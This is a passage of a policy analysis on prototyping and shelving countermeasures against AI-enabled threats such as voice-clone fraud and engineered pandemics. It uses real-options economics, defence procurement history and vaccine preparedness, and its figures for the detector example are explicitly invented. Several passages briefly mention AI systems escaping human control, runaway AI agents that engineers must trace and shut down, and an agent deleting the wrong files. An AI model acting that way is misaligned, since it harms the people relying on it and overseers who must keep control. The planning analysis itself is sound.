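# Holding AI countermeasures in reserve: what it costs to prototype, shelve and activate them

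## What it means to prototype a countermeasure and shelve it

A countermeasure is any product, service, rule or team that prevents or reduces the harm from a threat. Examples include vaccines, fraud filters, laws against impersonation and teams of engineers who can restore a hospital's computers. Prototyping and shelving a countermeasure means developing it far enough to know that it can work, then stopping before full production or deployment. The shelved item may be a design with its test results, an idle factory line, a signed contract, or a bill that no parliament has voted on yet. Most of the measured evidence on how well this works comes from weapons procurement and defence against biological attack.

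### Many threats, uncertain timing

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers risks including biological and chemical attacks that AI makes easier, cyberattacks, synthetic media for fraud and manipulation, and AI systems that escape human control. Each risk includes threats that need different defences. For example, a vaccine against one virus family may do nothing against another. Nobody can say which threat will arrive first. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that turn out not to work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

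Controls on the AI systems themselves, such as the training developers give models to refuse harmful requests, would remove the need for some of these defences. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that such controls become less effective as the technology gets cheaper. The computing used to train GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020; two years later the company Mosaic advertised the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3. The paper therefore argues for what it calls adaptation, which means accepting that an AI capability will spread and reducing the harm that follows. To defend against AI-written phishing emails, for instance, a company can keep its staff's contact details away from criminals, train staff to spot the emails that still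 arrive, and plant false documents on its servers so that what a thief steals is partly misleading.

All this costs money, and there is not much of it. Bengio and colleagues list a $2 million resilience fund from Microsoft and OpenAI, and grants from the UK AI Security Institute of up to £200,000 each and £4 million in all. Private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024. (The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but to a range of causes of which AI resilience is only one.)

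A tailored countermeasure works against one particular threat, as a vaccine against a single virus does. A broad one works against many. Offline backups, for example, help after ransomware, sabotage by an employee, or an AI agent deleting the wrong files. Broad countermeasures are often worth deploying at once because they are useful whichever threat turns up. Tailored ones are the natural candidates for shelving, since most of them will probably never be needed.

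For any one tailored countermeasure there are three choices. Take a detector that recognises cloned voices on bank telephone lines.

- **Wait.** Nobody spends anything until the fraud is plainly a problem. Research then starts from nothing while the losses mount.
- **Shelve.** A laboratory builds the detector, tests it on recorded calls, and stops. Someone keeps it current as new voice generators appear, and the banks agree in advance how they would install it.
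- **Deploy now.** Every bank installs it. Customers get protection from the first day, and the banks bear the full cost, false alarms included, even if the fraud never grows.

Shelving a prototype creates a real option, the right but not the obligation to invest further later. Shelving is a poor choice if the threat is already here, if the harm would be over before anyone could finish the countermeasure, or if upkeep costs nearly as much as deployment.

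### Forms of reserve, and five measures to compare them

| Form | Example for an AI-enabled threat | Work left at activation |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | A cloned-voice detector, tested but installed nowhere | Installation, staff training, tuning to the newest voice generators |
| Production capacity | A factory that makes protective masks at a low rate, in case an attacker uses AI to help start an epidemic | Hiring, materials, extra shifts |
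| Stockpile | Antibiotics in a warehouse against the same attack | Distribution |
| Contract | A fee to a cloud company for first call on its computers when defenders must search a lot of software for flaws at once | Calling in the capacity and moving the work onto it |
| Draft law | A power to suspend voice identification in banking once fraud losses pass a set level | Establishing that losses have passed it, then notice and enforcement |
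| Team | Engineers on call to trace and shut down a runaway AI agent | Assembling them and getting them access to the affected systems |

These forms often have to be combined. A vaccine prototype, for example, protects nobody without a plant to make the vaccine and a regulator able to authorise it. "Draft law" covers both a text awaiting a vote and a dormant power, which a legislature has already enacted but which takes effect only when a stated condition is met.

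Such different countermeasures can be compared on five quantities. Development cost is everything spent to get the countermeasure onto the shelf. Holding cost is what its owner must then spend each year to keep it usable. Activation is the decision to bring it into use and the work that follows, and activation cost is what is spent on that work. Activation time runs from the decision until the countermeasure reaches the people or systems it protects, which happens well after the first dose is made or the first copy of a program works. The fifth quantity is the chance that the reserve works when it is needed. Decay, the loss of usefulness through ageing, lost skills or a changed threat, lowers that chance.

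No form does well on all five. *Building Future Security* (1992), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, compares two ways to supply an army in a regional war. Stockpiled materiel is available immediately, but the government has to pay to make and store it, and it may become obsolete before anyone needs it. Planning to raise production when war comes avoids those costs, but it requires factory capacity that sits partly idle in peacetime, which makes the factory's other products more expensive.

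### Where reserves sit among resilience measures

Bengio and colleagues sort measures that make a society more resilient to AI by function. Resistance measures lower a shock's likelihood or severity beforehand, absorption measures keep critical functions going while it lasts, recovery measures restore normal life, and adaptation measures change society so that the next shock does less damage. A measure can serve several of these functions.

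Most of the obvious reserves are recovery measures, such as stockpiles of vaccines, antibiotics and medical equipment, procedures for rebuilding computer systems from offline backups, and incident response protocols. Some are absorption measures, such as backup infrastructure that keeps critical operations running while operators isolate infected machines. Resistance measures are harder to shelve. Screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences works only if it is already running when the attacker places the order. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, must also be in place before the attack. Such measures can stay in reserve only if a warning is likely to come first. Adaptation measures like liability rules and insurance work over years, but governments can draft them early.

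A reserve can belong to any of the four classes, because they sort measures by when they act, not by how much of the measure exists before the threat appears. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well any of these measures work in an AI context, and drew their examples from risks that did not involve AI. The relevant evidence on reserves also comes from older cases outside AI.

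### Rollover-plus

The idea of building weapons and then shelving them took hold in American defence policy in 1992. Les Aspin (1992), then chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, argued in *Getting the Right Defense and The Industrial Base to Produce It* that the United States could stop fielding every new generation of weapons. It had fielded each one during the Cold War to offset the Soviet bloc's larger forces, but no likely enemy now had forces that large, and the $300 billion defence budgets were gone.

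Aspin proposed to upgrade existing weapons, keep buying some current models slowly so that their suppliers survived, and buy a few exceptional weapons in small quantities. The fourth part of his strategy was "rollover-plus", in which engineers would design, build and test a prototype without any commitment to produce it. It would go into production only if the technology worked and was either needed against a new threat or expected to change how battles are fought. Otherwise the engineers would roll the technology and the lessons over into the next prototype, and so on through several cycles. His candidates were the next-generation tank and the Comanche helicopter, both then at an early stage.

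The "plus" was the ambitious part. Nacke (1994), in *Analysis of "Rollover-Plus"*, quotes an earlier speech in which Aspin said he wanted "production representative" prototypes, close enough to the final weapon to work out how a factory would make it and how troops would use it. Aspin thought the country might then produce perhaps every third generation of aircraft. In May 1992 Donald Yockey, the Bush administration's head of acquisition at the Pentagon, signed a similar policy of building successive prototypes and shelving them until there was warning of war. Vazquez (1995), an Air Force officer, objected in *Build-to-Shelve Prototyping* that both plans neglected the time crews need to learn to fight with a new weapon.

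### What a shelved weapon lacks

Vazquez worried more about losing users' input than about factories. Air Force tactics develop through constant exchanges among test pilots, tactics specialists and ordinary squadrons, and the squadrons submitted about 80 percent of the proposals for improvement. A policy that fields no squadrons loses those proposals. Only four of the 25 aviators he interviewed thought the testers and specialists had a high chance of working out sound tactics alone.

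Vazquez's historical case is the B-17 bomber. The Army bought 13 early models between 1935 and 1938, and rarely more than six could fly at once. He found virtually no archival evidence that their crews practised the "box", the formation in which bombers were supposed to defend one another without fighter escort. Crews worked it out in combat over Europe, and in one raid on Schweinfurt in October 1943 the Americans lost 60 aircraft, a fifth of those they sent. He does not claim that better formations would have decided the campaign. Thirteen aircraft were too few, but by his own account the Air Corps also spent much of the small fleet's time on publicity flights, including one to Buenos Aires.

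For modern fighters, he calculated an average of 46 months from the first flight of a production aircraft to what he called acceptable combat lethality. About 28 of those months are the recorded time to a minimum combat capability. The other 18 are less certain, because they rest on his estimate of when a squadron is really ready, which he based on the first major rewrite of the aircraft's tactics manual. During the 1991 Gulf War, some F-15 units declined to carry a new air-to-air missile because their pilots had hardly trained with it, according to one weapons officer who spoke anonymously. The missile worked, was available in the theatre and had been through at least three years of operational testing. A hospital's technicians might likewise decline to use an unfamiliar recovery tool in the middle of a cyberattack.

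Nacke, who had directed operational testing for the fighter programme that became the F-22, objected on production grounds. That programme's four flying prototypes had cost the Air Force more than $5.2 billion and each lead contractor close to $1.5 billion. Craftsmen had built many of the parts by hand, with tools and methods unlike those of a production line, and the contract required only that the aircraft take off. Prototypes good enough to test a factory process and a squadron's tactics would take at least six more years and another $8 billion. He asked who would shelve the result after spending that much, when its technology was already five to ten years old. Congress didn't like the cheaper version either, and complained in 1993 that rollover threatened to create a "science fair project".

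In June 1992 the Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that prototypes, as the Pentagon then built them, served mainly to show performance and left contractors unable to move efficiently into production. It proposed "prototyping-plus", which meant manufacturing small batches between full production programmes. Military users would get enough prototypes to develop tactics, test reliability and maintenance, and report faults, and making each batch would expose problems in the manufacturing process. Industry objected that firms earn their profits from production. The Office agreed and said the government would have to pay for prototypes in full. It was less worried about suppliers, because it expected most of them to survive on spare parts, upgrades and civilian work.

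Small batches reasonably address the concern about manufacturing but only partly address the one about users. Vazquez cites a flaw in early F-16s that threw the controls to their limit when the backup batteries failed, which destroyed several aircraft. Operational testing never found the flaw, because testers sensibly do not switch off all the power in flight, but several years of ordinary use did. Vazquez proposed buying whole experimental units, backed by networked simulators, while Nacke wanted to drop the "plus" and build cheap prototypes that answer only technical questions. Both men objected to much the same policy, but their disagreement reflects the main difficulty with shelving. Every step that makes a shelved countermeasure more certain to work also brings its price closer to that of deployment.

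An unproven production line is a much smaller concern for a voice detector than for a vaccine, because software costs almost nothing to copy. Untrained users are a concern for both.

One programme at the cheap end of the range was very successful. HAVE BLUE, a secret programme to test whether an aircraft could hide from radar, built two small demonstrators for $43 million, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Both crashed, but only after they had shown that the design worked, and in December 1978 the Air Force moved straight to developing the F-117 from them. By the dates Vazquez gives, the F-117 reached its minimum combat capability in October 1983, so activation took nearly five years even though the prototype was never shelved.

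Test data can stay useful far longer than hardware. Northrop flew experimental flying-wing aircraft in the late 1940s, and the Air Force cancelled them. Some 30 years later, the company went back to the flight records when it designed the B-2 bomber.

The policy came back in a more modest form. In January 2014 Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, defended buying a few prototypes of systems that the Pentagon knew it could not afford in quantity, according to Hencke, a Navy captain who worked in its prototyping office. Kendall wanted to make technical progress and keep design teams together. Prototypes bought for those reasons can be worth having even if nobody ever activates them, but they do little to shorten the years between a working prototype and a trained squadron.

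## How to value a countermeasure held in reserve

The best choice is the one that minimises the total loss a society should expect from a threat, which is its spending on defence plus the damage it suffers before the defence is in place. That total depends on the costs of developing, holding and activating a reserve, how long activation takes, and the chance that the reserve works. This reasoning comes from a branch of economics called real options.

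### Real options

A financial option gives its holder the right to buy something later, such as a share, at a price fixed today. If the share rises above that price, the holder can buy it at a discount, and otherwise loses only the price of the option. A real option, such as a shelved prototype, is the same kind of right over an actual project. The standard textbook, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), covers projects with unrecoverable costs and uncertain future value. A firm that can postpone such a project benefits from waiting for better information, so if it invests now, it should count the loss of that chance as part of the project's cost.

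Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives a small example. A firm can build a widget factory for $800, and the factory will make one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At 10% interest, the expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building now yields an expected profit of $300. The firm could instead wait a year and build only if the price has gone up. It would lose the first year's income, and half the time it would build nothing, but this plan is worth $386 today because the firm avoids building a factory whose widgets sell for only $50. The option to wait is therefore worth $86.

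If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the income it would lose by waiting outweighs the risk of regret. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) let both costs and benefits vary randomly over time and found that, under reasonable assumptions, a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

In Pindyck's example, the factory is built instantly, but a vaccine or a fraud detector takes months or years to develop. A government that spends nothing now can still develop a defence later. A prototype lets it do so sooner, so the prototype's value depends on how many months it saves and how much damage the threat does each month.

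Research also comes in stages, and paying for each stage buys the right to pay for the next, which economists call a compound option. Suppose a voice detector needs a $10 million feasibility test and then $40 million of development, and half of such ideas fail the test. A laboratory that must commit to both stages at the start spends $50 million, while one that can stop after a failed test spends an average of $30 million.

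*The role of the right valuation method* (Engelen and Cassimon, 2025) applies compound options to vaccine prices. Campaigners had accused the Danish firm Bavarian Nordic of charging too much for its vaccine against mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, at reported prices from $55 to $141 a dose. The paper's worked example is a fictitious vaccine, and its figures are not estimates for the real one. Its development includes discovery, animal and laboratory tests, three rounds of clinical trials and regulatory approval, at costs from $9 million for discovery to $86 million for the last round of trials. The launch costs another $35 million, and the firm then sells 100 million doses at $3.50 each.

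Engelen and Cassimon valued this project in two ways. The conventional method, which assumes that the firm carries on unless a trial fails, gives a value of minus $38.3 million. The options method also lets the firm quit at any stage if the market turns out badly, which raises the value to minus $1.4 million and lowers the break-even price from $7.28 a dose to $3.78. A donor who wanted the vaccine to exist would then have to add $28 million to the market price rather than $378 million.

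The size of that gap depends on how much the project's value might swing, which Engelen and Cassimon set at 72.45% a year using public financial data. Bigger swings make the freedom to quit worth more. No such figure exists for a detector that nobody buys until there is an attack. The break-even price is also calculated for the firm, so it leaves out what the vaccine is worth to everyone else. Despite both limits, a government should still pay for prototypes one stage at a time and keep the right to stop.

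### The expected cost of waiting, shelving and deploying

This worked example uses the detector of cloned voices on bank telephone lines. All its figures are invented, and dollar amounts are in millions.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Yearly chance that the threat arrives | varies |
| r | Discount rate, by which a cost counts for less each year it lies in the future | 5% |
| K | Cost of finishing and installing the detector once the threat has arrived | 100 |
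| L | Loss per month while banks have no protection | 200 |
| Tw | Months until protection if work starts from nothing | 12 |
| Ts | Months until protection if a shelved prototype works | 3 |
| q | Chance that the shelved prototype works | 0.7 |
| P | Cost of developing the prototype | 50 |
| m | Holding cost per year | 10 |
| D | Cost of deploying the detector everywhere now | 600 |
| u | Yearly cost of running it once deployed | 60 |

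Nobody knows when the threat will arrive, so the calculation averages over all possible dates. The chance that the threat has still not arrived after t years is e^(−λt), and a dollar paid after t years is worth e^(−rt) today. Multiplying the two and adding up over all future dates gives 1/(λ+r), which is the value today of paying a dollar every year until the threat arrives. A single dollar paid on the day it arrives is worth A = λ/(λ+r) today.

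If λ and r are both 5%, then A is one half, and a holding cost of $1 a year adds up to $10. (Strictly, λ is a rate. At λ = 50% the average wait is two years, and the chance of arrival within the first year is 39%.)

The expected cost of each choice follows.

- Waiting: A(K + L·Tw)
- Shelving: P + m/(λ+r) + A(K + L[q·Ts + (1−q)·Tw])
- Deploying: D + u/(λ+r)

The term in square brackets is the expected number of months of fraud, which is 5.7 here, based on three months if the prototype works and twelve if it fails and the laboratory has to start again. The formula for deployment has no loss term because the banks are already protected when the threat comes. Once the detector is in place, the banks run the same system under all three choices, so later running costs don't affect the comparison.

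| Yearly chance λ | Wait | Shelve | Deploy | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 96 | 290 | 1,754 | Wait |
| 5% | 1,250 | 770 | 1,200 | Shelve |
| 50% | 2,273 | 1,195 | 709 | Deploy |

At a λ of 5% a year, the prototype saves $480 million compared with waiting. Shelving is cheapest when λ is between about 1% and 11%, which corresponds to a threat that would come once in about nine to a hundred years. If the threat is rarer than that, the prototype isn't worth its upkeep, and if it is more likely, the full defence is cheaper.

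Shelving beats waiting when λ·L·q·(Tw − Ts) exceeds m + P(λ+r). The left side is the loss that the prototype can be expected to prevent each year. The right side is the yearly upkeep plus a yearly charge for the development money. The activation cost K drops out because it is the same under both choices. This slightly understates the cost of waiting, since a crash programme would also have to fund the research that the prototype had already covered.

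The formula for deployment is even more optimistic, because it assumes that a deployed detector always works. If the detector failed completely, the society would bear the full cost of waiting on top of what it had already spent. At λ = 50%, a failure chance of just over 21% would make shelving the cheaper choice again. A deployed system should fail less often than a shelved one, since daily use exposes faults, as it did with the batteries of the early F-16s. But both formulas should include a chance of failure.

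The losses L are often the weakest input. *Cost-effectiveness of vaccination strategies to control future mpox outbreaks in England* compared vaccinating people before an outbreak with vaccinating them only in response to one. For the same disease and vaccine, vaccinating only in response was the best strategy when the calculation left out the cost of the public health response, but vaccinating beforehand was best when it counted work lost to illness.

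### Decay and updating

A detector trained on the voice generators of 2026 would become less likely to work the longer it sat on the shelf, but the calculation so far has held the prototype's chance of working constant. Suppose this chance falls continuously at a rate δ, so that after t years it is q·e^(−δt). Averaging over arrival dates as before then multiplies q by (λ+r)/(λ+r+δ).

If δ = 0.5, the detector loses about 39% of its remaining chance of working each year. At λ = 5% the multiplier is one sixth, and the effective chance of success drops from 70% to less than 12%. Shelving then costs 1,295 and is the worst of the three choices, because the society pays for a prototype and an average of twenty years of storage, then has to start again anyway.

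Shelving beats waiting only if updating brings the effective chance back above 17%, and it beats deployment as well only if that chance exceeds 22%. If the prototype starts at 70%, the chance exceeds 22% only while δ stays below about 0.21.

A laboratory could instead let the detector decay and restore it to 70% once a year. The chance would fall to 42% before each update, and the effective average would be 55%. Shelving would then cost $902 million before the updates. It would remain cheaper than deployment with updates of up to $31 million each, more than half the cost of the prototype. At $10 million an update, the total would be about $997 million, well below the other two options. Repeated research therefore makes up most of the cost of holding a fast-decaying countermeasure, and a budget that covers only storage provides little value.

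A prototype loses less of its value to decay when the threat is likely to come soon, because it spends less time on the shelf. At λ = 50% and the same δ, the multiplier is about one half instead of one sixth.

Some countermeasures lose effectiveness through use instead, which is a reason to hold them back. *Investing in antibiotics to alleviate future catastrophic outcomes* asks whether Britain should keep a new antibiotic in reserve for an influenza pandemic or prescribe it now. In such a pandemic, many patients would catch bacterial infections that existing pills could not treat, and would need a drip in hospital. Like the model above, this one has a random date for the pandemic and a yearly storage cost, but the drug loses effectiveness only once doctors use it widely and bacteria become resistant. The base case assumes a one in 150 chance of such a pandemic each year.

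If hospitals could treat half of those patients, holding the antibiotic back would be worth $578 million. If they could treat only a fifth, it would be worth $2.2 billion. If they could treat four fifths, holding it back would lose $1.1 billion, so it would be better to prescribe the drug at once. The drug's yearly benefit during the pandemic has to be about a thousand times its yearly benefit in normal times for the reserve to be worthwhile.

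A fraud detector may lose some of its effectiveness with use, as an antibiotic does. Once every bank is running the detector, criminals can test their forgeries against it and adjust them until they get through, which they can't do while it stays in a laboratory. Deployment would then raise the yearly cost u, because the developer must keep updating the detector as criminals learn to evade it.

### What advance vaccine capacity is worth

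The most complete valuation of a real reserve concerns vaccine factories. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) estimates what the world would gain by building spare capacity before the next pandemic. The programme would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year after that, and aims to make enough vaccine for 70% of the world's population within six months.

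With the programme, vaccination in the next major pandemic has an expected value of $735 billion after costs. Glennerster and colleagues assume that without the programme, the world would still make vaccines quickly, building factories before regulators had approved any vaccine. Vaccination would then be worth $231 billion. The reserve therefore adds $504 billion by reaching the 70% target about seven months earlier.

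The estimate rests on these main assumptions:

- A pandemic at least as severe as Covid-19 has a chance of about 1% in any year.
- The discount rate is 4%, and 8% of the capacity wears out each year and needs replacing.
- Drug companies rent the spare capacity between pandemics, which recovers 70% of its cost.
- There is an 80% chance that some vaccine works, and vaccines can prevent only half of the harm that other measures leave.
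- A human life counts for $1.3 million, an average for the whole world.

The result is robust to changes in the assumptions. If pandemics are half as likely as estimated, the gain falls to $293 billion. Waiting becomes the better choice only if they are at least twenty times less likely than estimated. In the model, a bigger programme with an initial investment of $113 billion would raise the gain to $705 billion.

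At a frequency of 1% a year, the hypothetical voice detector would narrowly fail to be worth keeping in reserve. Vaccine capacity would easily be worth its $5 billion a year in upkeep at the same frequency, because L is so large. Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that reaching April 2021's Covid-19 vaccine capacity three months sooner would have been worth $3 trillion.

Two of these assumptions have no obvious counterpart for most AI threats. The estimate of λ comes from a record of 476 epidemics since 1600, 271 of which have figures for deaths and duration, and no comparable record exists for runaway AI agents. The model also assumes rent between emergencies, which a vaccine plant can earn by making other vaccines, but a detector for one kind of forgery has no other customers. Without rent or a long record, only very large potential losses or very cheap upkeep can justify a reserve.

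### Where the comparison with financial options fails

Traders can price a share option precisely. The best-known method, the Black–Scholes model, needs five inputs, which *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* lists: the price of the underlying asset, the fixed purchase price, the time left before the option expires, the size of the asset's price swings, and the risk-free interest rate. Traders can look up nearly all of these. The method works because a trader can combine the option with trades in the share so that the risks cancel out, and a riskless combination must earn the risk-free rate.

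No market exists for protection from cloned voices, so nobody can build that combination. For such cases, Pindyck advises working out the value of each strategy and picking the best, which is what the three formulas do. The result depends heavily on the chosen discount rate. The gain Glennerster and colleagues found doubles to $1,045 billion at 2% and shrinks to $328 billion at 6%.

The lack of a reliable λ is a bigger problem, but it weakens the case for shelving less than one might expect. Suppose half the experts put the chance of the threat at 50% a year, the other half put it at 0.2%, and a government has no idea whom to believe. Averaging the costs in the table gives 1,184 for waiting, 743 for shelving and 1,231 for deploying. Shelving has clearly the lowest average cost, even though it isn't the best choice under either view, because it avoids a disastrous cost under both. Shelving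 is better still if we count the government's option to switch to deployment should the pessimists turn out to be right.

Schöttler, Van der Pol and colleagues (2022), in *Building Bridges*, took a similar lesson for vaccines from Dutch water engineering, where planners face comparable uncertainty about future needs. They recommend testing each option under several scenarios and adopting any that helps in all of them as a no-regret option. Planners who put a number on an option should treat it as indicative only. That seems right for AI threats too. The formulas are more useful for showing which assumption would change the decision than for setting a budget.

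Shelved countermeasures also differ from shareholders' options in that using one can delay another. Two shelved detectors may depend on the same engineers, and one advance in AI could make both necessary in the same week. If the engineers can install only one at a time, the second takes six months instead of three. In the example, that adds 2.1 months of expected losses, or $420 million as of the day of need. A government that values each reserve separately will miss this and overestimate how much protection the whole collection provides.

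Unlike the holder of a share option, who exercises it when that is profitable, a government may hesitate to activate a countermeasure because the evidence is disputed, the measure is unpopular, or the threat's first victims have little influence. In the formulas, the government decides on the day the threat arrives. Each month of hesitation costs another L whether or not there is a prototype, so delay does not affect the choice between waiting and shelving, but it makes both more expensive relative to deploying now. At λ = 5%, each month's delay adds $100 million to the expected cost of shelving, and after 4.3 months deployment becomes the cheaper choice. A government that expects to argue for half a year before activating anything should therefore deploy more now, even against fairly unlikely threats, or settle the argument in advance.

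### Do short AI forecasts favour deploying now?

Forecast timelines for AI progress became much shorter in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the new forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. All the forecasters expect that an AI system able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

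If a threat arrived the moment such AI did, those chances would imply a λ of roughly 40% to 90% a year. In the example, deployment is the better choice whenever λ is above 11%. On this reading, a society that believes the forecast should deploy its defences rather than hold them in reserve.

That argument is right about any single threat that is both likely and severe, but it is weaker as a general rule because forecasting what AI can do is different from forecasting a particular attack. Suppose AI brings a 50% yearly chance of some serious new harm that could take any of twenty equally likely forms, each with its own tailored countermeasure. Each form then has a λ of only 2.5%. At that rate, shelving costs 597, waiting 833 and deploying 1,400. Forecasts of short timelines therefore favour deploying broad defences, which help whichever form the harm takes, but they leave a large role for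 shelving tailored ones.

Money is the other difficulty. Suppose now that all twenty threats really do have a λ of 50% each, and a government has $1 billion to spend at the start. It can shelve all twenty countermeasures, which lowers expected costs by about $21.5 billion compared with waiting. Or it can deploy one and shelve eight, which lowers them by about $10 billion. Deployment is the better choice for each threat taken alone, but it uses up the budget twelve times as fast. A government short of money should therefore shelve widely first, and deploy with whatever is left. (This assumes that it could activate several at once, which, as with the shared engineers, it might not.)

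Short forecasts create a problem for shelving too. The formulas treat the prototype as finished on the first day, but if it takes 18 months to develop, there is a 53% chance at λ = 50% that the threat arrives first. Deployment takes at least as long, so the delay reduces the value of deployment as well. Short forecasts most favor measures that already exist and only need to be bought, such as offline backups.

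The forecasts have also changed a lot. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by Lifland and Kokotajlo in February 2026, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, which they later raised to about 75%. By April one of the group's forecasters had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In August the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up in AI research that the group now believes has happened. The direction of the latest change is a good reason to raise λ, and changes this large also favour defences that a government can scale up quickly when the next one comes.

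### Does faster research make shelving pointless?

The second argument about AI leads to the opposite conclusion. If AI can do the research for a countermeasure in weeks, a society can wait until it knows what it needs. In the formulas, faster research shortens Tw, so the prototype saves fewer months and is worth less.

There is direct evidence of faster research from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports the result that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with AI assistance responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the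 tests. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone accounts for a speed-up of 1.7 times.

Suppose that the detector's twelve months consist of nine months of research and three of installation in the banks, and that shelving removes the nine months of research. If AI makes the research 1.7 times as fast, Tw falls to 8.3 months. At λ = 5%, waiting then costs $879 million and shelving costs $659 million, so shelving's advantage shrinks from $480 million to about $220 million. Research would have to become more than four times as fast for waiting to cost less.

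That could happen soon. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, and Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The case for keeping finished prototypes of software-only countermeasures may not last long.

Other effects of the same progress partly offset this. Faster research also makes prototypes cheaper to build and update, which lowers P and m. If AI cut the cost of the $50 million prototype and its upkeep to a quarter, research would have to become nearly seventeen times as fast, rather than four times, before waiting became the better choice. Attackers get faster as well, which raises λ and perhaps L. The evidence also comes from well-defined tasks with clear answers. AI may do much less to shorten a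 task like getting forty banks to agree on how they will treat a suspicious call.

Physical work sets a firmer limit. About two years passed between the detection of Covid-19 and the production of enough vaccine for 70% of the world's population. Glennerster and colleagues found that most of that time went on increasing production after approval, and relatively little on discovering or testing the vaccines, so an AI that designed a perfect vaccine in an afternoon would remove only a small part of the delay. Setting up a production line takes months, because technicians have to learn to get good yields at each plant and regulators must approve each one separately. At its peak, world production of mRNA vaccine was 580 million doses a month. At that rate, making two doses each for 70% of humanity would take more than a year and a half.

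In such cases a shelved design also saves little if no factory can make it. As AI speeds up research, a reserve keeps its value only if it covers the steps that stay slow. For vaccines, that means having plants, materials and trained staff ready. For a voice detector, it means having the banks' installation plans, the contracts and the legal permission to block suspicious calls in place. If AI cuts the nine months of research to one, the three months of installation become the largest part of the delay. Preparing the banks so that installation took one month would save two months of losses, worth $200 million today at λ = 5%, even if nobody had started writing the detector's code.

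## Prototype vaccines and how far to develop them

Vaccines provide the best record of how activation time depends on how far a prototype has been developed. Ebola and related viruses have caused several outbreaks since 2022. In one, vials of a matching vaccine were already stored in the same city as the first patient, while in another, developers had little more than a design. The time until the first person at risk received a matching vaccine ranged from four days to six and a half months.

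### One virus to stand for a family

Researchers know of about 120 viruses that cause disease in people, and developing a vaccine against each is not feasible. The *Pandemic Preparedness Research Approach* of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) instead proposes working by virus family. Viruses in the same family have similar structures and behaviour, so a vaccine design that works against one may work against another after a small change. The virus that researchers study to represent the rest of its family is called the prototype pathogen. The research, detailed in NIAID's *Pandemic Preparedness Plan* (2021), has five steps.

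1. Researchers choose the representative. It should be a threat in its own right, but its resemblance to its relatives matters more. Lassa virus or Junin virus could stand for the arenaviruses. Zika virus is dangerous but a poor guide to other flaviviruses, so NIAID studies it for its own sake.
2. They find the target. This means working out the structure of the proteins on the virus's surface and which parts of them antibodies attach to.
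3. They build the tools for measuring success: stocks of virus, blood from survivors, laboratory tests for antibodies, and animals that fall ill in much the same way as people.
4. They test candidate vaccines in small animals, then in monkeys, then in people. A Phase 1 trial checks safety and immune response in a few dozen healthy volunteers, and a Phase 2a trial does so in a larger group. NIAID's support ends there. Only a trial among people likely to catch the disease can show that a vaccine prevents it.
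5. When a relative of the prototype causes an outbreak, developers put the new virus's version of the protein into the same design.

The fifth step still requires making and testing a new vaccine. *Single-dose VSV-Sudan virus vaccine protects from lethal Sudan virus infection* reports on a vaccine carrying the surface protein of Sudan virus, a close relative of the best-known Ebola virus. A single dose protected macaques even when given only a week before infection. A vaccine of the same type carrying the Ebola virus protein did not protect macaques from Sudan virus. A stockpile against one virus may therefore be useless against its nearest relatives.

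### From MERS to Covid-19

Coronaviruses are the standard example of a successful transfer. MERS, a coronavirus disease that appeared in 2012, has killed about a third of the people diagnosed with it. The spike protein the virus uses to enter cells changes shape as it does so, and the most useful antibodies attach to the shape it has before the change. By 2017, researchers at NIAID and their university partners had found that replacing two of the spike's building blocks with a stiffer one held it in that shape.

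The virus that causes Covid-19 has a similar spike. After Chinese scientists published its genetic sequence in January 2020, the American company Moderna designed a vaccine with the same two replacements in 36 hours. The first volunteer received a dose about nine weeks after the sequence was published. The 36-hour figure comes from *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds the development of vaccines against epidemic diseases.

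NIAID's parent agency, the National Institutes of Health, says the MERS work played a crucial role (NIH, 2024). That is probably right, but developers also had a head start from their platforms, the reusable base technologies into which they insert a threat-specific part. Moderna had worked for years on messenger RNA vaccines. Oxford University used ChAdOx1, a modified chimpanzee virus that carries the spike gene into human cells, and left out the two replacements. Its vaccine worked too, though less well in trials than Moderna's. A good platform could evidently yield a working vaccine without the best-known finding about the virus family, though perhaps a less effective one.

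Neither head start shortened the large trials much. Designing one vaccine took a day and a half, but British and American regulators authorised their first Covid-19 vaccines eleven months later, in December 2020.

### What prototype programmes cost

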